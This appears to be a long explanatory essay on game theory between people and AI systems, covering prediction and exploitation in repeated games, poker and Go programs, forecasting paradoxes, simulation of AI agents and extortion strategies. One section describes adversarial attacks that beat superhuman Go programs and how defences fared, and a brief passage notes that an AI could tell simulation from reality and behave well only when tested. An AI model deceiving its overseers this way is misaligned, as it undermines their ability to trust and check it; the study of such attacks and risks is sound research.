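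Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3%. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, it gained an average of about 0.065 per play. Someone choosing by coin flip would almost never lose by this much over so many plays, since the result is more than six standard deviations from an even split. But the edge on each play was small, so the machine could build a large lead only over a long match.

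Tian and colleagues built a program based on level-k reasoning. Their level-0 player expects the opponent to repeat its last choice. With two actions, the chain of best responses returns to its starting point after four steps, so the program only has to distinguish four kinds of player. It assumes people move between levels after wins and losses, and it uses Bayes' rule after every round to update its estimates of how they do so. Even when its estimate of a person's level is certain, it plays the winning reply only about 95% of the time, which makes its method harder to work out.

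Thirty volunteers each played two matches of 150 rounds. The program hid treasure on the left or the right, and the person chose where to dig. In one match the program used its predictions, and in the other it chose at random. The volunteers didn't know how the program worked or that it had two versions. The program beat 27 of the 30 when it used its predictions. When it chose at random, its average winnings stayed close to zero because, by the minimax theorem, neither side could expect to gain from the other.

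The result is weaker evidence that people think in levels, because every level in this game amounts to either repeating the last choice or switching. A program that only tracked when people switch would have much the same information.

People also choose actions at the wrong frequencies when one action looks more attractive. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi designed a competitive game in which equilibrium play gives both players the same average payoff. Each player has an action that can earn 100 points, the highest possible payoff. One player should usually choose it, but the other should choose it only a third of the time. Among 64 people who played in pairs, those in the second role chose it about 48% of the time in the first block of 100 rounds and 45% in the second. Only 15% of the players in that role finished ahead of their opponents.

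In another experiment, 76 people played the same game against two learning programs. The simpler program responded to how often the person had chosen each action so far. The more sophisticated one also allowed for the effect of its own past moves on the person. People in the favoured role earned less against the sophisticated program, but Griessinger and colleagues found no difference for people in the other role. One possible reason is that a simple program can already exploit a steady lean towards one action, which leaves little for a better predictor to add. (The game was not strictly zero-sum, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply to it exactly.)

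### People and language models against the same opponents

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison for current AI systems. Wang and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in which 411 people played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs. They had four language models play each program 20 times under conditions as similar as they could make them.

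Seven of the programs spent 90% of the time following a fixed rule, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. The other eight looked for patterns in the opponent's moves and played to beat the move they predicted. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. This scoring isn't zero-sum, but a player who chose each move with probability 1/3 would win a third of the rounds on average against any of the programs.

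Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 all won more often than people did. Much of their advantage against the fixed rules came from finding the patterns sooner, and their final win rates were similar to people's. They also did better than chance against two of the harder rules, while people did not. No player could beat the hardest rule. The fourth model, the open GPT-OSS 120B, did worse than people, and its win rate against the fixed rules fell as the games went on.

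People won less than a third of their rounds against the two hardest pattern-seeking programs, so they would have done better by choosing moves at random. The same programs failed to exploit the three stronger models, but those models won only slightly more than a third of their rounds.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues investigated the difference with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves computer programs. They used it to search for short programs that predicted each player's next move. The program for people tracked only how often the opponent had played rock, paper and scissors. The programs for the two Gemini models tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 tracked what followed each pair of moves. The researchers treat these programs as hypotheses that fit the data and don't claim that the players actually used these methods. None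 of the programs allowed for an opponent who was predicting the player in return, which would explain why even the best models gained so little from the pattern-seekers.

No person played against a language model in this study. But it found that people leave patterns that simple programs can exploit, and that language models from late 2025 find patterns faster than the average person, so a model of that kind would probably beat most people over a few hundred rounds. Models have improved quickly, since most of the older ones in Zheng and colleagues' experiments lost to a program that people beat comfortably. But a person might also find patterns in the model's play, since even the frontier models that Shadarevian and colleagues tested didn't randomise properly.

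### Exploiting people or playing close to equilibrium

These machines won by adapting to their opponents. A program can instead play as close to equilibrium as possible and profit from whatever mistakes the opponent makes. In matching pennies this wins nothing on average, because equilibrium play amounts to flipping a fair coin, and heads and tails do equally well against it. In poker it can win a great deal, because someone who calls a large bet with a hopeless hand loses money on average to an equilibrium player, even if that player doesn't know who makes this mistake or why.

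Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's poker programs beat professionals mainly in this way, Libratus at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017 and Pluribus at the six-player game in 2019. Both built their basic strategies by playing against themselves, using versions of *counterfactual regret minimization*, a method that needs no data about human play. At each decision, the program records the regret for each possible action, which is how much more that action would have earned than the current strategy did. It then shifts probability towards the actions with the highest regret. In a two-player zero-sum game, the program's average strategy over all of training approaches an equilibrium.

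No-limit poker is too large to solve completely, so programs solve a simplified version that treats similar situations as identical, then work out the details of a situation when they reach it. When cards are hidden, recalculating one part of the game in isolation can make a program easier to beat, because the right way to play one hand depends on how the player would have played others. For example, a bluff works only if the same bet could have come from a strong hand. Brown and Sandholm addressed this problem in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) by limiting how much a recalculation can add to an opponent's possible winnings.

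The minimax theorem covers only two-player games, so Pluribus had no comparable guarantee, and the evidence for its strength is its results. Both programs beat the best human players without a model of human weakness.

Playing close to equilibrium wins less than it could against a weak opponent, as when GPT-6 Astra kept bluffing against a model that called every time. But trying to exploit an opponent's mistakes is risky. Suppose a person shows heads 60% of the time. An AI that always guesses heads wins an average of 0.2 chips a round. If the person notices and switches to tails, the AI loses a full chip every round until it adapts. Guessing heads less often reduces the possible gain and loss in the same proportion. A cunning player could also show a false pattern while the stakes are low and reverse it when they rise.

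*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) measured this risk in randomly generated zero-sum games. It tested strategies designed to profit from the unreliable choices of quantal response players. Some of these strategies lost heavily against a perfectly rational opponent, a risk that an exact equilibrium strategy avoids, but a more cautious variant lost much less.

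### Safe exploitation

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the goal of safe exploitation as profiting from an opponent's errors while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. In 2015, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm worked out when this is possible. In their method, the exploiter has an allowance that depends on how the match has gone, and it may depart from equilibrium only if its worst-case loss would not exceed that allowance.

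In one version of matching pennies, the person may also pass by paying the AI half a chip. The value of the game is still zero, because the person never has to pass. An AI that flips a fair coin averages zero when the person shows a coin and gains half a chip when the person passes. Each pass is a gift, since it gives the AI more than the value of the game. After four gifts, the AI has an allowance of two chips that it can risk on predictions. If it guesses heads instead of flipping the coin and is wrong twice, the allowance is gone and it returns to the fair coin. If it guesses correctly, the allowance grows. Either way, its average over the whole match can't fall below zero.

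Lucky wins don't count towards the allowance. Suppose an AI wins a chip by chance in the first round and then stakes it on a prediction. A clever opponent can take the chip back. If the AI loses the first round instead, nothing makes up for the loss. Against this opponent, the AI therefore averages half a chip below the value of the game, so its strategy is not safe.

Ordinary matching pennies has no gifts. An AI that plays by flipping a fair coin averages zero whatever the person does, so the AI's allowance never rises above zero. A strictly safe AI therefore can never exploit anyone, even a person who shows heads a thousand times in a row.

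Dropping the demand for perfect safety changes this considerably. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines minimax play with regret minimization and proves that a player can exploit a suboptimal opponent with "essentially no expected risk" in repeated zero-sum games. An AI could accept a small fixed loss over the whole match, stake only that amount on its early predictions and stop if the money runs out. Against a predictable person, its winnings would keep growing with the length of the match. (Rules that no opponent can exploit without limit can also protect the weaker player, as discussed below.)

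In large games, a program with only an approximate equilibrium also lacks the exact value it is supposed to protect. Jeary and Turrini replace that value with the worst-case payoff of the program's own strategy, which is a lower guarantee but one the program can use. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) proposes departures from equilibrium based on frequencies observed during play, and uses a certificate calculated for the original game to decide whether to deploy them.

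An AI can therefore exploit a person's mistakes while staying cautious. It can start near the equilibrium strategy, wait for the person to make mistakes, and risk only what it has gained from them. A person who plays the equilibrium strategy would still lose nothing to such an AI on average.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Go has no hidden information, so an equilibrium strategy doesn't need to randomise. But it has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to compute perfect play. A program can be far better than any person and still have serious weaknesses in positions that neither people nor programs normally reach.

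Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such positions in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't inspect the network's internal settings. After training with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the attacker won more than 97% of its games against a version searching deeply enough to be superhuman.

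Even amateurs could beat the attacker at Go, but it beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined its options ten million times per move, which can take more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

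The attacker beat KataGo despite being worse at Go because it was much better at predicting its opponent. It predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own network, while KataGo modeled every opponent as playing the way KataGo would. KataGo had learned almost entirely from games against copies of itself, and those copies never used this attack.

People could exploit the same weakness, though only after another machine had found it. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked, superhuman KataGo program in more than 90% of games on a public server. The expert won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

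KataGo's developer responded by adding ring-shaped positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For the second, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

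| Program under attack | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on examples of the attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already faced. After the nine rounds of training, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to earlier attackers. Finding a new attack also became harder in some conditions. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games when the defender used 512 search steps but only 4% when it used 4,096. Yet Tseng and colleagues could always find a working attack, and most of the effective ones were variations on the original ring. People easily recognise these variations, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation.

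The third defence changed the type of network and the weakness survived, which rules out the original network type as the explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, because a program that trains only against its equal gains little from exploring unusual strategies. They suggest training against more varied opponents, or letting the defender keep learning during an attack.

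All the attackers relied on a fixed target they could play against as often as they liked. A person who can run a private copy of an AI system may have the same opportunity, but loses it if the developer keeps changing the system or limits access. Nobody can copy a person this way, but an AI that deals with millions of people could practise on the habits they share.

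## When does being the better predictor hurt?

A better forecast can only help a player in a zero-sum game, but it can hurt when the players' interests partly align, because people may behave differently once they know that an AI can foresee their choices. The standard example is Chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both suffer if neither does.

### Four versions of Chicken

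A person and an AI drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. As before, the person's payoff comes first.

| | AI swerves | AI goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Person swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Person goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each player's payoff depends on whether the AI can forecast the person's choice, whether the person knows this, and whether the AI can commit.

| Situation | Person's average | AI's average |
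|---|---|---|
| No forecasts, and both players mix | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The AI forecasts in secret | 3 | 3 |
| The AI forecasts openly | 4 | 2 |
| The AI visibly commits first | 2 | 4 |

Suppose there are no forecasts and the person swerves with probability *s*. The AI averages 3*s* + 2(1 − *s*), or 2 + *s*, from swerving and 4*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + 3*s*, from going straight. These averages are equal when *s* = 1/2. The game is symmetric, so the AI also swerves half the time, and each player averages 2.5.

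Now suppose the AI can foresee the person's choice, but the person doesn't know this and still mixes. Half the time the person is about to swerve, so the AI goes straight and gets 4. The other half, the AI swerves and gets 2, for an average of 3. The person also averages 3, because the AI avoids every crash.

A person who knows about the forecasts will see that they now always get 2 for swerving and 4 for going straight. So they go straight, and the AI foresees this, swerves and gets 2. If the AI could visibly lock its steering wheel straight ahead before the person chose, the person would get 1 for going straight and 2 for swerving. They would swerve, and the AI would get 4.

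An open forecast in effect lets the person move first. In the checking game, the person had to publish a rule so that the AI could see their strategy before it chose. In Chicken, the AI predicts the strategy, so the person gets their Stackelberg value of 4 without publishing anything.

The AI's forecasts don't have to be perfect for the person to exploit them. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) gives a formula for how accurate they must be to change the other player's choice. If the AI is right with probability *p* and always acts on its forecast, the person averages 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from going straight and 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from swerving. Going straight is better whenever *p* is above 1/2. But if a crash gave the person −100 instead of 1, *p* would have to be above 98%. The worse the crash, the more confident the person must be in the AI's forecasts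 before they can exploit them.

The harm also has a limit. An AI with perfect forecasts can always choose the best reply to the other player's action, so it never gets less than its security level, which is 2 in Chicken. Open forecasting can take away only what the AI would otherwise have earned above that level.

### When extra information cannot hurt

Someone who makes a decision alone never loses by learning more for free, because they can ignore what they learn. Abraham Neyman showed in *The Positive Value of Information* (1991) that the same is true in games, provided the other players don't know about the extra information.

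A formula from Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, makes the reason clear. If the person takes each action *b* with probability σ(*b*), and *u*(*a*, *b*) is the AI's payoff from replying with *a*, then foreseeing the person's action is worth

*V* = Σ σ(*b*) max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *b*) − max over *a* of Σ σ(*b*)*u*(*a*, *b*).

The first term is the AI's average payoff when it knows each of the person's actions in advance, and the second is the highest average payoff it can get knowing only their probabilities. The first can't be smaller, since the AI could always choose the same action whatever it forecasts. In Chicken with a person who chooses each action half the time, *V* is 3 − 2.5, or 0.5.

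The formula holds the person's probabilities fixed, which is reasonable only while the forecasts are secret. Once the person knows about them and always goes straight, *V* is zero, because an AI that knew this habit would swerve without a forecast. The AI loses only because the person's behaviour has changed.

The AI's forecasting skill is hard to hide over many rounds. If both players chose independently at random, they would make the same choice half the time, both swerving or both going straight. A perfect forecaster never makes the same choice as its opponent, and the chance of that happening by luck ten rounds in a row is 1 in 1,024. The AI could hide its skill by ignoring some of its forecasts, but it would give up part of the gain.

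### The paradox of omniscience

Steven Brams studied the same problem with God in mind in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Superior Beings*. His paradox is that an omniscient player can do worse than an ordinary opponent who knows about the omniscience.

Brams, a political scientist, looked for the paradox in the simplest games, the 78 structurally different ones in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. He found it in six, including Chicken. In all six, the person gets their best outcome and the omniscient player gets a worse one. In two more games, the person gets only their second-best outcome, and another outcome would be better for both players.

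The paradox occurs in six of the 78 games, or about 8%, but that share is a poor guide to how often people encounter it, because real situations aren't spread evenly across the possible games. In his preface to the 2007 edition of *Superior Beings*, Brams calls the book "emphatically not a scientific work". Besides omniscience, he considered the ability to keep moving, to refuse to move and to make threats. According to the closing chapter, the superior player gains nothing from any of these three powers in 31 of the 57 games without an outcome that is best for both players.

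Brams proposed a way to resolve the paradox, which he later developed into his "theory of moves". Players start at some outcome and take turns choosing whether to stay or move, looking ahead to where the moves will lead. In Chicken, players who look far enough ahead can settle on both swerving. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that this does not resolve the paradox for normal games, in which each player simply chooses a strategy. This objection seems right, since allowing further moves creates a different game. Brams's rules may still suit a long dispute, where an AI could reconsider after seeing what the person did, but they don't help an AI that has only one chance to swerve.

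A more serious problem is deciding what to compare the forecaster's payoff with. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the effect of open forecasting depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. Chicken has a mixed equilibrium, one in which the AI always goes straight and gets 4, and one in which it always swerves and gets 2. Open forecasting leaves the AI worse off than in the first two equilibria, but no worse off than in the third.

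In other games, being the better predictor can help. Suppose a person and an AI's owner want to meet but prefer different cafés. If they meet, each gets 2 at their own favourite or 1 at the other's, and if they miss each other, both get 0. In the mixed equilibrium they often miss each other and average 2/3 each. If the AI openly predicts where the person will go, the person goes to their own favourite, knowing the owner will follow, and the owner gets 1 instead of 2/3.

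The same paper contains a game that avoids this ambiguity, because it has only one equilibrium before anyone can forecast.

| | AI chooses up | AI chooses down |
|---|---|---|
| Person chooses left | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Person chooses right | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the person whatever the AI does, so the person chooses left, and the AI chooses down and gets 2. If the AI openly forecasts the person's choice, the person can choose right instead. The AI's best reply is then up, which raises the person's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers the AI's from 2 to 1. Brams compared the forecaster's outcome with its opponent's, so his count would leave out a game like this, in which both players end up with their second-best outcome. His six games are therefore not a complete list of those in which forecasting hurts the forecaster.

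### When the forecaster wants people to know

Openness can also make a forecast valuable. Brams and Kilgour found eight games in which sufficiently accurate open forecasts lead to an outcome that is the best or second best for each player, even though that outcome is not an equilibrium in fixed actions. One of these games fits a loan in which an AI decides whether to lend and a person decides whether to set aside enough money to repay.

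| | AI lends | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Person prepares to repay | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Person plans to default | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

Without forecasts, planning to default is better for the person whatever the AI does, so the AI refuses to lend. If the AI forecasts the person's choice with accuracy *p* and lends only when it predicts repayment, the person averages 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from preparing to repay and 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from planning to default. Preparing to repay is better when *p* is above 3/4. At 90% accuracy, the person averages 2.8 and the AI 3.8, compared with 2 and 3 without forecasts. The AI has to make its accuracy known, because a secret forecast would give the person no reason to prepare to repay.

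When the person plans to default, the AI does best by refusing, which hurts them. This differs from Chicken, where the AI does best by swerving if the person goes straight, and so rewards them for behaviour the AI dislikes.

Brams and Kilgour's reading of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis illustrates how much the effect of forecasting depends on the players' preferences. Many analysts have treated the crisis as Chicken. In that game, if the United States had been an open forecaster, it would have given way and the Soviet Union would have kept its missiles in Cuba. Brams and Kilgour argue that the United States actually preferred an air strike to leaving the missiles in place, partly because Robert Kennedy said that the Americans would remove the bases if the Soviets did not. With that ranking, accurate forecasting leads to a Soviet withdrawal and a compromise. Their account fits what happened,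 but they chose the ranking knowing the outcome, so the fit does not test the theory.

### How a simple player can blackmail a sophisticated one

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, because a negotiator who cannot concede may force the other side to do so. Gilboa and Samet showed in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (1989) that a limited mind can bring the same advantage.

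In the model, two players play the same game forever. One has unlimited reasoning ability, while the other can use only a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's action determines the next state. The automaton must be connected, meaning it can get from any state to any other.

This requirement rules out strategies that can punish an early move forever, which Fortnow and Whang call "vengeful" in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*. The stronger player can therefore experiment against a connected automaton until it understands how the automaton works, then settle into the sequence of actions with the highest payoff. Losses during the experiments don't matter, because the players care only about their average payoff over the endless game. Learning and then best-responding is a dominant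 strategy for the stronger player, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy against every connected automaton.

The weaker player can take advantage of this. Fortnow and Whang use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose a person plays against an AI by the following rule, which needs only five states:

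- Defect until the AI cooperates, then cooperate for one round.
- If the AI cooperates in that round too, start again.
- If it defects, defect for three rounds and then start again.

Once the AI has learned the rule, it can always defect and get 1 per round. It can cheat whenever the person cooperates, which brings it 0, 4, 1, 1 and 1 over five rounds, for an average of 1.4. Or it can cooperate throughout, which brings it 0 and 3 in turn, for an average of 1.5. So it cooperates, and the person averages 3.5, more than the 3 they would get if both always cooperated. The person's demand works because the AI is sure to adapt to it. If the AI were known to defect for ever against anyone who made such demands, the rule would earn the person only 1. (A later section takes up more general forms of extortion.)

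The opposite holds in zero-sum games, where Gilboa and Samet proved that the stronger player can drive the automaton's long-run payoff down to its security level, even if the automaton isn't connected. Fortnow and Whang's comparison with matching pennies shows why. An AI that can predict which side of the coin the person will show wins 1 either way, so the person has no way to reward or punish it. The AI can eventually learn to predict every move of an automaton that doesn't randomise, because the automaton has only finitely many states. A person who plays like such an automaton then loses every round and gets −1, the most a player can guarantee without randomising. They could bring their average back to zero by flipping a fair coin to choose each move.

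The blackmail result depends heavily on the game being endless. Fortnow and Whang describe automata that defect until the AI happens to play one particular sequence of actions. Against a 21-state automaton of this kind, the AI could play for more than a million rounds without finding it. The AI needs far fewer rounds in matching pennies, because it can learn from every loss.

If the weaker player can use any efficient computer program instead of a finite automaton, a more powerful program can still learn to beat every such program in matching pennies. But in the prisoner's dilemma, there are efficient programs against which no other program can find even a nearly optimal reply. So a weaker player with only moderate computing power can deprive the stronger player of its dominant strategy, but only when their interests partly agree.

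### Paying to simulate an AI

Because an AI is a program, someone with a copy may be able to run it and see what it will do, which makes that person the better predictor. Kovařík and colleagues model this by adding an action that lets one player pay a cost *c* to learn exactly what the other will do and then choose the best reply.

In the paper's main example, Alice can let a company's AI manage her savings. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and the company takes $150,000. When Alice can't simulate the AI, she keeps her money and neither side gains anything. The example then adds the option to simulate the AI for $7,000.

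The new game has an equilibrium in which the company's AI defects 7% of the time. Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Blind trust earns her 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25 (in thousands of dollars), and simulation earns her the same amount, 0.93 × 25 − 7. The company gets 25 by cooperating and 150/6, also 25, by defecting. Both sides do better than before, but they could still be stuck in an equilibrium where Alice walks away.

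Lowering the cost of simulation reduces the AI's defection rate in proportion, but it does not make Alice simulate more often. She still has to simulate five times in six to keep the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose both players would do better than in any equilibrium without simulation if the simulated player could commit to an action. Then, except in games with certain exact ties, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both, as long as the simulator gives up a small enough payoff to simulate. In zero-sum games, simulation can help only the simulator.

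Being the better predictor can also harm both players. In another example, two people could start a business together and earn 100 each. One would then protect their share with a four-letter password. The other partner would go to jail for a wrong guess, so guessing at random among 456,976 passwords is not worth the risk. But a partner who could simulate the password's owner would learn the password and steal the money. Expecting this, the owner refuses to start the business. Both would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use, and the partner who can simulate has no way to promise not to.

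### Knowing the odds but not the action

These results assume that the simulator can predict even random draws. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, simulation reveals the probability of each action a program might take, but not which action it will take.

Picking a password at random protects it from a predictor, but randomizing can also destroy trust. Suppose Bob owns a robot that Alice can choose to trust. If she trusts it and it cooperates, they each gain 20. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Alice will trust the robot if she simulates it and finds that it always cooperates. She will also trust one that cooperates 99% of the time, so Bob prefers to send that one, since he gains more when it defects. He can keep lowering the rate to 100/120,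 or about 83%, where trusting the robot gains Alice nothing on average. Because simulating uses resources, it would then leave her with a net loss, so she doesn't simulate, and without simulating she won't trust the robot.

A third option can save the arrangement. Suppose Alice can also trust the robot partially. She and Bob then gain 10 each if the robot cooperates, but if it defects, she loses 25 and Bob gains 25. If the robot's cooperation rate falls below 75/85, or about 88%, Alice does better with partial trust than with full trust. Bob wants her full trust, so he has a reason to keep the rate from falling below that level.

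Suppose simulating Bob's robot reduces Alice's payoff by 2. In one equilibrium, Bob has a 92% chance of sending a robot that cooperates 88% of the time, and otherwise sends one that always defects. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise chooses partial trust. On average, she gets about 3.4 and Bob gets about 17.2, whereas both would get nothing without simulation. Alice therefore benefits from simulation even when it reveals only the odds that the robot will cooperate, but most of the gain goes to Bob.

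Kovařík and colleagues acknowledged in their 2023 paper that simulation also has practical limits. The owner may supply the wrong program or change it afterwards, and a capable AI may be able to tell a simulation from the real situation and behave well only in the simulation.

### How often could people turn the tables on an AI?

A person can gain from an AI's forecasts in a standoff like Chicken only if they know about the forecasts, are willing to carry out a plan that would be disastrous if the forecast were wrong, and face an AI that can't commit first. All these results are theoretical. Individual users probably meet all three conditions only rarely.

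Knowledge is the easiest condition to meet, at least loosely. People already adjust to what they believe about an AI, choosing lower numbers in the guessing game when they think they are playing against language models. But in Chicken, the person has to be confident that the AI has forecast this particular choice and will act on the forecast, which takes more than a general belief that AI systems are clever. If a crash is worth −100, even someone who thinks the AI is right 95% of the time should swerve.

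Resolve is harder, because an accurate forecaster also sees through bluffs. If someone plans to go straight but would lose their nerve at the last moment, the AI will treat them as someone who swerves. Anger may make people more determined, as discussed below, but a fixed rule can hold them to a position without emotion. A bank clerk with no authority to lend above a limit can't give in and exceed it, however well the AI understands the clerk. This suggests that institutions are better placed than individuals to benefit from being predictable.

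The third condition depends on how people build and deploy the AI. If its developer published a fixed policy of going straight in Chicken and let outsiders verify it, the AI would get 4 and the person 2. That gain would come from the AI's credibility, since committing to go straight requires no forecast.

The harm in the password example requires much less of the weaker player, who only has to stay away. Suppose a person would pay up to $100 for something that costs an AI's owner $40, and considering the offer takes $5 worth of their time. If they expect the AI to work out their limit and charge exactly that, they expect to lose $5, so they ignore the offer and the owner earns nothing. A binding promise to charge $70 would earn the owner $30. This seems a more common way for an AI's predictive skill to hurt its owner than a contest of nerves, because many people can ignore an offer without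 any special resolve.

Ordinary habits can also work like Gilboa and Samet's automata. If a person always walks away from prices above $50, an AI that learns this will do best to charge $50, even though it knows the item is worth $100 to them. The person loses a worthwhile purchase whenever the AI tests the habit with a price between $50 and $100, and the habit won't keep the price down if the AI has a reason to hold out. An AI that sells only to this person has no such reason once it has learned the habit, but one that sells to millions might, because each concession could teach other customers to make the same demand.

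## What can a planner extract from someone who learns while playing?

In Gilboa and Samet's work, the weaker player gains from a fixed rule because the stronger player is sure to adapt to it. A stronger player can also benefit from how a weaker one adapts. People tend to repeat what has worked for them, and an AI that knows this can plan a whole course of play around how they will learn. The planner's gain depends on how the other player learns and on whether that player thinks the plan could change.

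### A strategy that enforces an unfair split

In the standard repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found a family of simple strategies that can force an opponent to accept an unfair share, which theorists had generally assumed was impossible.

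Call the players X and Y. X only has to remember the last round, and cooperates with a probability that depends on its outcome: *p*₁ if both cooperated, *p*₂ if only X did, *p*₃ if only Y did and *p*₄ if neither did. Let *v*₁ to *v*₄ be the shares of rounds with these outcomes over a very long match. X cooperates in a share *v*₁ + *v*₂ of all rounds. Since every round after the first follows one of the four outcomes, that share also equals *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄. So, whatever Y does,

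(*p*₁ − 1)*v*₁ + (*p*₂ − 1)*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄ = 0.

X can choose the probabilities so that this equation ties the two players' scores together. Across the four outcomes, X's payoff exceeds the mutual defection payoff of 1 by 2, −1, 4 and 0, and Y's exceeds it by 2, 4, −1 and 0. Suppose X sets

*p*₁ − 1 = φ(2 − 2χ), *p*₂ − 1 = φ(−1 − 4χ), *p*₃ = φ(4 + χ), *p*₄ = 0.

Here χ is the *extortion factor*, which is at least 1, and φ is any positive number small enough to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1. If *x* and *y* are the players' average scores, the equation becomes φ[(*x* − 1) − χ(*y* − 1)] = 0, and therefore

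*x* − 1 = χ(*y* − 1).

With χ = 3, X's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as Y's does. If φ = 1/26, X cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperate, 1/2 after only X cooperates, 7/26 after only Y cooperates, and 0 after both defect. Y's best response is to cooperate every time. X then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, so Y averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and X averages 41/11, or about 3.73.

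| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner's average | Fully cooperative opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| No limit | 4.33 | 1 |

As χ rises, Y has less reason to cooperate, which limits how high X can sensibly set χ. At χ = 1 the family includes *tit-for-tat*, which copies the opponent's move from the previous round.

A related rule lets X fix Y's score at any level from 1 to 3. If X cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes, Y averages 2 however Y plays. Press and Dyson point out that X could then raise or lower this score according to an arbitrary feature of Y's last thousand moves, and so train Y to produce that feature. X cannot fix their own score in the same way.

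The extortioner's advantage comes from commitment. None of these rules requires X to predict anything. X doesn't need the better memory either, because Press and Dyson prove that Y cannot escape the enforced relation by remembering more of the match. Like Gilboa and Samet's automaton, a person with a set of dice could extort an AI that adapts.

### Why the victim can refuse

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of opponent. One, whom they call evolutionary, keeps adjusting towards whatever raises their own score and gives no thought to X. In simulations with χ = 5, opponents of this kind started from constant defection and improved in small steps. They ended up cooperating fully in every run, which gave X the maximum of 3.94. (Press and Dyson have no proof that this always happens.)

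The other kind of opponent realises that X has a strategy and might change it. For this player, the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both worse off. With χ = 3, if Y refuses to cooperate, Y loses about 0.91 points a round and X loses about 2.73. If X gave in and offered a fair split, Y would gain about 1.09 points a round over the extorted score. Y would therefore need 50 fair rounds to make up the points lost in 60 rounds of refusal.

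Refusal achieves nothing if X has fixed its strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch". An opponent who knows this can accept 1.91 or get less. An AI that visibly cannot revise its policy is therefore a stronger extortioner than one that watches for resistance, however clever the second one is. But two extortioners do badly against each other if neither changes strategy. If each enforces χ = 3 on the other, both equations hold only when both players average 1.

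### How people respond to extortion

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a computer. Two programs were extortioners, with χ equal to 3 and 1.5. The other two were *generous*, meaning they enforced a similar relation measured down from the mutual cooperation payoff of 3. For every point the student fell short of 3, the strongly generous program fell three points short.

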